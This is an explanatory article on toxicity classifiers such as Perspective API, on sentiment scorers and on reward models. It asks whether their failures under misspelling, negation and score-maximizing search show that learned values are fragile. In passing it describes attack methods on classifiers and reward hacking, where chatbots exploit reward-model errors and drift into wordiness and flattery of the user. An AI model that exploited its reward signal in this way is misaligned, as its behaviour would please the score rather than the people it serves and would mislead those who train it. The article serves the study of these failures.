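# Toxicity classifiers as evidence about the fragility of learned values

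## What are toxicity classifiers, sentiment scorers and reward models?

A text scorer is a machine-learning model that rates some quality of a piece of writing with a number. Toxicity classifiers score how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. Sentiment scorers rate how positive or negative a text is. Reward models score AI systems' answers to predict which ones people would prefer, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that score well. Each of these scores is a proxy, meaning that people use it in place of what they care about, usually because asking a person about every text would take too long.

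A single word or an odd spelling can fool many toxicity classifiers. Some people who work on AI safety take this as a warning that any learned stand-in for human values will fail once something searches hard for its mistakes. Others answer that these classifiers were small models trained on poor labels, so their failures are weak evidence about the much larger reward models now used to train chatbots.

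### From labelled examples to a score

Developers collect texts and pay people to label them. When several people rate the same text, developers can train a model to predict the share who chose a label. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are close to the labels. The trained model can then score texts that nobody has rated.

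The simplest design is a "bag of words" model, which gives each word a learned weight and ignores word order. The model adds the weights of the words in a comment to a baseline, then puts the total z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the baseline is −2, "idiot" has a weight of +4, and every other word has a weight of 0. A comment without "idiot" scores 0.12. A comment that contains it once has a total of 2 and scores 0.88, whether the comment is "You are an idiot" or "I felt like an idiot, sorry".

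More elaborate models replace each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. They then pass the sequence through a neural network, so the score depends on the order and combination of words. They usually still convert the final result to a number between 0 and 1.

### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against harassment and censorship. Other software sends it a text and gets scores back. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017. Fortune (2017) had reported before the launch that The New York Times and Wikipedia had already been working with it for months. Moderators at the Times read about 11,000 comments a day by hand, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's launch announcement, *When computers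 learn to swear*.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", then merged their ratings into a single label (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). The raters saw each comment without the conversation around it. Jigsaw also advised clients against fully automatic moderation, saying that such models will always make some mistakes.

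Perspective is a service, and Jigsaw changed the model behind it several times. Early work used a bag of words, and a later version used word embeddings. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes a convolutional network, a fairly small design that picks up patterns in short runs of text. By 2022, according to *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), Jigsaw was training a larger multilingual model and then distilling it into small single-language networks trained to copy its outputs.

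The newest generation relies on pretraining, which means training on a large body of general text before training on the task's own labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a model to fill in missing stretches of text, drawn half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from the wider web, and then trained it on 38 million labelled records. They built versions with 102 million and 268 million parameters. The larger went live in December 2021 for ten new languages, while English stayed on an older model. A result about "Perspective" is therefore a result about one version in one language, and Jigsaw often updated the versions without notice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which rescoring one benchmark with a later version cut the number of texts marked toxic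 by 49%.

The score estimates the chance that a reader would call the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means seven people in ten would call the text toxic. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the manual for a different Google service, gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may get the higher probability although the second is more violent.

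Researchers disagree about whether a score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it that way because Jigsaw calibrated the model, adjusting its raw outputs to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. In a balanced set, a score of 0.9 corresponds to nine toxic texts for every harmless one. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. Readers also disagree about what is toxic. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants differed in some way on 85% of the comments.

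Perspective still became widely used, handling 500 million requests a day at its peak, and developers of language models adopted it too. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 half-sentences from the web, had language models continue them, and used Perspective to score the results. Even after a harmless opening, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had about a 50% chance of producing at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5 in 25 attempts. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used this kind of test. Developers also ran Perspective over training data and removed what it flagged. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. When developers use Perspective for both, its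 mistakes affect what the model learns, and the evaluation then fails to detect them.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites the progress of AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets. These help with old comparisons, but nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text, so most of the experiments that made Perspective notorious can't be repeated.

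### Sentiment scorers

Sentiment scorers are built the same way, with a simpler label. The oldest are word lists that count "excellent" as a plus and "dreadful" as a minus. Trained versions often learn from reviews, because the reviewer's star rating already serves as a label. One widely used public dataset contains 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, with high ratings counted as positive and low ones as negative. Scores may run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. Companies use these scorers to track opinion about a product across thousands of posts, where individual errors matter little as long as they roughly cancel out.

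### Reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons. People find it hard to score answers consistently, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The user's preference for the second answer is the training label.

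The reward model gives each answer a score r, which can be any number, and the standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer scores −0.5, the gap is 2. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88% of people would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. A reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Here it is 0.13 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 2.13 if they chose Zuma. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over all pairs.

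Developers usually build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then use the scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring answers for training is much more demanding than sorting comments for a moderator.

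The amount of preference data used to train reward models varies widely. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 project on training reasoning models, used 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used 26 million. Language models selected or labelled most of these, guided by a smaller set that humans had checked.

| | Toxicity classifier | Sentiment scorer | Reward model |
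|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 102 and 268 million parameters in Jigsaw's 2022 models | From a word list to a few hundred million parameters | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in Skywork-Reward-V2; up to 70 billion elsewhere |
| Pretraining | Little in early versions; comments and web text by 2022 | None in older versions, general text in newer ones | Yes, inherited from a language model |
| Labels | Ratings of single comments: hundreds of thousands in 2017, 38 million records by 2022 | Star ratings or positive/negative tags, often tens of thousands | Choices between two answers: 82,000 to 26 million pairs |
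| Breadth | One quality, with sub-scores such as insult and threat | One quality | Overall preference, including correctness, safety and style |
| Intended use | Helping human moderators | Tracking opinion | Training chatbots and picking their best answers |

The contrast between small classifiers and large reward models is accurate for the early versions of Perspective but less so for the later ones. The smallest Skywork model is a little over twice the size of Jigsaw's larger 2022 model, and Jigsaw's labelled records outnumber the *Nemotron-Cascade* pairs by more than 400 to 1. The two kinds of model differ more clearly in the range of things they judge, since no toxicity classifier ever had to tell a correct proof from a wrong one, as some reward models do.

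### Three ways to fail

A scorer can fail on ordinary text, written with no thought of the scorer. MIT Technology Review found that Perspective gave "I fucking love this" a toxicity of 94%. A scorer can make such errors and still have excellent test results. Gehman and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. Ordinary errors often increase under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film plot and a complaint about a car's steering, so a sentiment scorer trained on film reviews may misjudge car reviews. Biased labels can also cause errors, even without distribution shift.

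A scorer fails on edited text when it handles the original correctly but its score changes after a perturbation, a small edit that leaves the meaning unchanged for a reader. Lees and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping letters for lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", in up to half of the positions. Every model they tried got worse as the swap rate rose. Their own model recovered fully after further training on text with 30% of its letters disguised, so a developer who knows what edits to expect can fix at least some of these failures.

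The remaining kind of failure appears when some process searches for text with an extreme score. Optimization pressure is how hard that process searches. Gehman and colleagues found that when GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote 25 texts with no prompt, the highest Perspective score among them averaged 0.44. With 100 texts it averaged 0.65, and with 1,000 it passed 0.9 for most of the five models they tested. The models hadn't changed; the highest score rose because there were more texts to pick from. Many of the top-scoring texts may have been vile, but you can't tell from the score alone which were vile and which were harmless texts that the classifier scored wrongly.

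Edits and searches overlap. A troll who tries forty misspellings that still read as the same insult, then posts the one with the lowest score, is running a small search. Reinforcement learning searches far more intensively and need not keep to any original text, since it changes the chatbot itself over many rounds. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a chatbot trained this way can exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model without getting any better. Developers therefore commonly limit the search by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from where it started.

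High accuracy on ordinary text does almost nothing to rule out failure when a search selects for high scores. If a scorer gives one text in 10,000 a score that is far too high, a moderator who reads 100 random comments has about a 1% chance of seeing such an error. A search that generates 100,000 candidates from the same source will produce about ten. It will select one of these errors if that text outscores the best of the texts that deserve their scores.

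## How could a broken toxicity classifier be evidence that values are fragile?

Years before Jigsaw launched Perspective, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human values would be hard to teach to a machine and that getting them slightly wrong would be very harmful. His arguments are the reason someone might look to a comment filter for clues about future AI.

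### Value fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive in detail from human morality. His main example is boredom, the wish not to keep doing the same thing. An AI with every human value except that one might find the best experience and replay it forever. An AI that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, would pursue the feeling without discovering anything. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that not every blow would do this.

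Value fragility is the claim that if an agent strongly optimizes for values that are slightly wrong, most of what people care about will be lost. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, explains why optimization would magnify the error. Suppose an agent maximizes a proxy U that its designers hoped would match the true value V. An option can have a high U because it is good or because U overrates it. An agent that searches hard for the highest U will therefore tend to choose options that U overrates.

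Readers disputed Yudkowsky's claim from the start. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a comment thread on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all the supporting posts and still disagreed. Another commenter accepted that relentless optimization of a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Experiments on classifiers provide evidence about how likely a learned score is to contain errors that a search can find, but they can't settle that dispute.

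### Teaching a category by examples

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Magical Categories* (2008) is about how such errors arise. It criticizes a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build that recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic motivation. This amounts to making a sentiment scorer the goal of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by then its recognition would be better than any human's, so it wouldn't make such a silly mistake.

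Yudkowsky's answer depends on the number of possible categories, which is too large for any realistic set of examples to single out one. A category sorts every possible object into members and non-members. Objects with three yes-or-no features come in 8 kinds, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible categories. If a teacher labels five of the kinds, 8 categories still fit the labels, one for each way to sort the other three kinds. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65536) possible categories of them.

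When several categories fit the training examples, which one the learner learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. That may not be the category the teacher meant. For example, if the photos of smiles and frowns include no molecular smiley faces, they fit "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" equally well.

A good test result doesn't show which category a classifier has learned. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted 100 new photos perfectly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The test didn't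 reveal this because the 100 new photos had the same difference in weather.

Some borderline cases don't exist yet when people write the labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Labelled photos of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not help a machine decide whether switching off her life support was murder. People judge such a case by drawing on other values, which were not used to label the photos.

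The essay also objects that smiles are the wrong goal. A powerful enough machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Failures of toxicity classifiers are evidence about errors in learning a category, but they are much weaker evidence about the danger of choosing the wrong category.

### Right on nearly every natural input

Modern neural networks have learned many things that nobody could have written down by hand. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), the blogger Zack Davis grants that this makes an AI's values less likely to leave something out, much as image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces. But he warns that a function that an AI uses to judge whether an action looks good might be "right virtually all of the time on natural inputs" and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, because the search could find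 unnatural inputs on which the function behaves very differently.

Davis illustrates this with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They sampled points from two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million sampled points. A correct boundary would have been a sphere between the two. The network had instead learned an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and most of its axes ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. It would therefore misclassify some points on the two spheres, although none of these were among the 10 million sampled.

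Researchers have long disagreed about whether better training can remove such errors. In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by the methods of the time would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool a model and then train the model on them. He expected it to work, at least against small alterations to images, if the network was big enough and had enough data. He thought classifying every slightly altered image correctly would take more of both than classifying most images correctly.

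Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view. He cites Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who trained image classifiers in this way and then searched for small image changes that still fooled them. Those changes also altered what people saw in glimpses of up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The classifiers had apparently come to respond to images more as people do. A commenter on the post objected that adversarial training requires developers to specify the allowed attacks and the correct labels, which is hard when the attacker is a superintelligence that can change almost anything in the world.

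Davis applies the worry to chatbots in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a critique of the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character. He welcomes language models' nuanced grasp of human values but doubts that their concepts match human ones closely enough to be "robust to optimization". He also sees reason for optimism because developers can train chatbots on preference ratings from an AI, sometimes with better results than ratings from people. That would be hard to explain if the AI's idea of a good answer were only a shallow imitation.

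### The argument in premises

Toxicity classifiers seem to offer a small test of this worry, on a real product and something people really do value. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Toxicity classifiers are learned proxies for something people value, roughly a discussion that rudeness doesn't drive anyone out of.
2. They score well on held-out data, the labelled texts that developers keep out of training.
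3. They fail when someone edits the input or searches for text with an extreme score.
4. Developers train stronger value proxies, such as reward models, in the same way.
5. So the stronger proxies will fail too when something searches hard for their errors.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in this form, though several authors come close. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) imagine a neural network that serves as a learned measure of what is good. Another AI told to maximize that measure would have an incentive to find its errors, "similar to adversarial examples". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds the converse, that a value function no adversary could exploit should be safe to optimize. Both papers start from adversarial attacks in general.

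The closest published version of this argument is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It argues that all current machine-learning systems that solve non-trivial tasks are probably exploitable, so any plan that uses one model to train or check another is at risk. It rates the danger as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the training pushes the chatbot to exploit the reward model. Its evidence comes from image classifiers, language models and programs that play Go, though it concedes that image classification is "a poor proxy for transformative AI".

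Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, is closer in subject matter. For a course on AI alignment, he edited the stories in a dataset of moral dilemmas, which substantially lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on it. He concluded that accuracy is a poor overall measure of such models, a much weaker claim than premise 5.

If the conclusion is true, it shows that a search can find errors in the score, which isn't enough to establish that values are fragile. Yudkowsky's claim also requires that pursuing those errors would lose most of what people care about, and that the AI's own goals contain errors of the same kind. The conclusion also doesn't depend on toxicity classifiers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a related one from research on reward models and chatbots, arguing that finite feedback can't guarantee that a system learns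 the intended goal or that its good behaviour lasts outside training conditions.

### Objections to each premise

The argument generalizes from toxicity classifiers to reward models, so it works only if the classifiers fail for a reason that also applies to reward models. Critics can point to a relevant difference between the two at every premise.

Under Premise 1, toxicity is a fair sample of human values, but it is only one narrow quality. A model can classify most comments correctly by spotting insults, with little grasp of what hurts people or why. Reward models have to judge answers on almost any subject, so spotting words would help them much less. But a model that judges a broad range of questions can still fail. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, judged moral dilemmas of all kinds, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes how adding "if it makes everyone happy"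 could make it approve of anything, even genocide.

Labels are a problem for Premise 2 because held-out texts usually get theirs from the same pool of raters as the training texts. A high test score may therefore only show that the classifier has copied the raters' habits. If they marked nearly every comment containing some word as toxic, then a classifier that reacts to the word has learned what they taught it. Better labels might prevent that failure, but preference labels can also train a model to behave badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness and excessive agreement with the user among the results of optimizing imperfect scores.

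The failures in premise 3 come largely from small models. If Christiano is right that a network can be big enough for ordinary inputs but too small for altered ones, these failures are unsurprising. *Optimus* (2025), which describes a method for keeping toxic content out of chatbots' training, cites work finding that the best attacks on older text classifiers don't work well on classifiers built from large language models. Its own test used an attack designed for these newer classifiers. On offensive language, the attack reduced the classifier's recall, the share of toxic texts it caught, by only 2.86%.

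Greater ability doesn't always bring robustness, however. FAR.AI reports an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo. This is weak evidence about models with general knowledge, because KataGo can only play Go.

The main objection to premise 4 concerns pretraining. Developers fit both toxicity classifiers and reward models to human judgements, but a reward model usually inherits a language model's broad knowledge of what people mean and care about. The labels then only have to pick out concepts the model already has, such as the concept of an insult.

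A 2026 result from Anthropic fits this picture. Its researchers trained Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Harmful behaviour then fell to zero in a very different test, in which Claude faced its own dilemmas while using software tools. A few examples seem to have brought out a much broader disposition, though the result doesn't show whether that disposition would survive a determined search for exceptions. The objection is also weaker for the newer versions of Perspective, since Jigsaw pretrained those too.

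### How much should a failure change anyone's mind?

The critics can accept that reward models may fail. What they dispute is how much the failure of a toxicity classifier adds to the case. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

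One hypothesis is that all learned proxies are fragile. Another is that only weak ones are, where "weak" means small models with little pretraining and poor labels. The probabilities below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

Suppose a toxicity classifier has a 0.98 chance of failing under attack if all learned proxies are fragile, and a 0.90 chance if only weak ones are. If it fails, someone who started at 50% for the first hypothesis should move to about 52%, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. The failure is weak evidence because it was very likely under either hypothesis.

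Now suppose researchers attack a strong reward model that has a 0.9 chance of failing if all learned proxies are fragile and a 0.3 chance if only weak ones are. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the same person's confidence that all learned proxies are fragile from 50% to 75%.

| Result (illustrative numbers) | Probability if all are fragile | Probability if only weak ones are | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
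|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier fails | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Toxicity classifier holds up | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Strong reward model fails | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Strong reward model holds up | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

A toxicity classifier that held up would have been much more informative than one that failed, because we would have expected failure under almost any hypothesis. So it was reasonable to run these experiments, even though their usual result, failure, is only weak evidence about whether learned values are fragile.

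This result depends heavily on the 0.90 chance that the classifiers would fail if the problem were confined to weak models. Someone impressed by their test scores might have put that chance at only 0.5, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.96 and raise a prior of 50% to 66%. People who find the failures alarming may simply have expected more of small classifiers than the critics did.

Many similar studies don't make up for a low likelihood ratio. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.09, would have a combined ratio of about 2.3 and raise a 50% probability to 70%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Studies of toxicity classifiers often test the same product, or models trained on similar comments, and try similar tricks. If one classifier relies on insulting words, the next one probably does too, whichever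 hypothesis is true.

Suppose that after the first failure, each later one has a probability of 0.995 if all learned proxies are fragile and 0.99 if only weak ones are. Nine more failures then raise the total likelihood ratio from 1.09 to only 1.14, and all ten studies together raise the probability that all learned proxies are fragile from 50% to 53%. One test of a large pretrained model with careful labels could change that probability far more, because its result is harder to predict. The test would be even more useful if the researchers recorded how much searching the attack took, because whether a model fails after ten tries or ten million matters a great deal for premise 5.

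## Do these scorers respond to meaning or to particular words?

How much we can learn about reward models from a toxicity classifier's failures depends on why the classifier fails. A leading explanation is the lexical shortcut, in which a model relies on words that were associated with a label in training, regardless of what the text means. A model can learn such a shortcut even when every training comment is labelled correctly.

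### A classifier that only counts words

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest kinds of text classifier, compares how often each word occurs in toxic and in harmless comments. It ignores word order and multiplies the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. For toxicity, the calculation comes to this:

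odds that a comment is toxic = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Each ratio is the word's frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones.

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A neutral sentence contains one word that is nine times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and the rest of its words are equally common in both. The odds become 9 to 9, and the sentence scores 50%. A second word with the same ratio raises the odds to 81 to 9, or 90%. Adding a friendly word that is nine times as common in harmless comments brings the score back to 50%.

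The first 50% is correct as an average, because half of all comments containing that word are toxic. The only error is applying that average to a sentence whose other words would show any reader that it is harmless. The 90% may be wrong even as an average. If the two words always appear together, the second adds no information and the true figure is still 50%, but the model gives 90% because it counts the same evidence twice.

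This simple model predicts two other failures. Naive Bayes usually leaves out any word that never occurred in training, so a misspelled insult has no effect and the score falls back to 10%. The word "not" is about as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so its ratio is close to 1, and "you are not an idiot" scores about the same as "you are an idiot".

A word-count model can also be right for the wrong reason. Jurafsky and Martin train one on five very short film reviews and test it on "predictable with no fun". It correctly labels the review negative, with a probability of about 65%. But "fun" appears only in a positive training review and "no" only in a negative one, and together the two words slightly raise the probability of a positive label. The model gets the right answer because of "predictable" and because three of the five training reviews were negative.

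Neural networks can take account of word order, so they don't have to rely on particular words. But training discourages a shortcut only if the examples include enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Misspellings and negations

Jigsaw opened a public demonstration of Perspective in February 2017. Later that month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine abusive phrases from the demonstration site, with toxicity scores from 79% to 91%, and made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the abusive words. All nine then scored between 2% and 20%. One misspelling cut a phrase's score from 84% to 20%.

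The team also negated the insults in the same nine phrases, so the comments denied that anyone was stupid or a moron. The scores fell by only 6 to 15 points. One comment's score went from 91% to 84%, and the lowest score of the nine was still 65%.

A word-count model would produce both results. It would also produce the finding that when an altered word lowered one phrase's score, it lowered the scores of other phrases too. But the sample was nine demonstration phrases with hand-picked edits, and the paper doesn't report how many edits failed. It also describes Perspective as "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of toxic words. The experiment shows that these failures could be very large in early 2017, but not how common they were.

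Unfamiliar words could also raise a score. Hosseini and colleagues found that most random or misspelled words scored 34% on their own. Later that year, the ConceptNet blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported that "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4% and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" scored 21%. The Perspective team told the post's author that such names scored higher because of how the system handled words outside its vocabulary, and that the vocabulary included all the typical white American names. If that is right, the same design choice could have lowered the score of a disguised insult and raised the score of an unfamiliar name.

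### Identity words

Other false alarms involved common words for religion, race and sexuality. ConceptNet found that "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, while the same sentence about Islam scored 66%. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, according to an Engadget report in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw responded to such criticism by calling Perspective an "early-stage machine learning technology" that would improve.

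Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports an audit which found that raters had correctly labeled most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender as toxic. People had mostly used these terms in abuse, and there were too few harmless uses for the model to learn that the terms themselves were neutral.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested this explanation at Jigsaw. They trained convolutional networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and listed 51 identity terms. One of them, "gay", appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 ÷ 0.5). A word-count model would give that score to "I am a gay man". The same calculation gives about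 19% for "Muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual".

To measure the bias, the team created 77,000 short texts by putting each identity term into the same set of sentences. Half were toxic ("I hate all …") and half were harmless ("… people are just like everyone else"). A model that responded to meaning would wrongly flag harmless sentences equally often for every term, but the original model's error rates varied widely between terms.

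The team then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms, which enlarged the training set by less than 4%. They balanced the data within each length range, because toxic comments tend to be short and the networks were also sensitive to length. They measured the bias by adding up the gaps between each term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. This sum fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead raised it to 77.72, so extra text alone didn't help.

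This is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the problem, since the team changed the data but kept the same network design. But more than two-thirds of the measured bias remained, and the method works only for words that someone thought to list. The improvement was not visible in the ordinary test on held-out Wikipedia comments, where the average AUC was 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 for the less biased one.

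### HateCheck

Functional tests can reveal shortcuts that an ordinary test set would miss. Each one is a set of short cases that checks one ability of a classifier. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) assembled 29 functional tests for hate speech, which they define as abuse that targets a protected group or people for belonging to one. This is narrower than toxicity, since insulting a stranger's driving is toxic but not hateful.

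HateCheck began as a list of 59 abilities that a classifier might be tested on, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. The researchers dropped abilities that required context outside the text and those on which people disagreed, such as handling humour. Each of the remaining 29 became a test. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

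Five trained annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label 99.4% of the time. The team removed the remaining cases, along with every other case built from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

The team tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018. The team trained one on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000, and only 5% to 6% of the tweets in each set were hateful. The other two systems were commercial. The team tested Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020 and SiftNinja, a moderation product from Two Hat, in January 2021. The table shows the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

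| Cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All cases | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Direct threats against a group | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Negated hate ("No [IDENTITY] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Negated praise ("[IDENTITY] lives do not matter") | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
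| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Slurs used hatefully | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate containing swear words | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
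| Altered spellings of hate (range over five tests) | 43.9–69.9 | 37.6–58.6 | 68.2–88.7 | 0.0–22.5 |

Perspective caught every direct threat, but it also flagged 96.2% of the sentences that rejected hateful statements and about five in six of those that quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The two BERT models made these two mistakes slightly less often but missed more of the hateful cases. Because 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a program that called every text hateful would have been right more often than either BERT model.

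SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it rarely flagged anything, and a program that never flags anything would score 100% on that test. It flagged 9.0% of the hateful cases and 13.4% of the harmless ones, so it was more likely to flag harmless text. It caught only 2.9% of the negated praise, which shows that it hadn't learned what "not" does to a sentence.

A fairer summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. It is 69% for Perspective, 56% and 57% for the BERT models, and 48% for SiftNinja, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. For comparison, the four language models tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) scored 95% to 97%.

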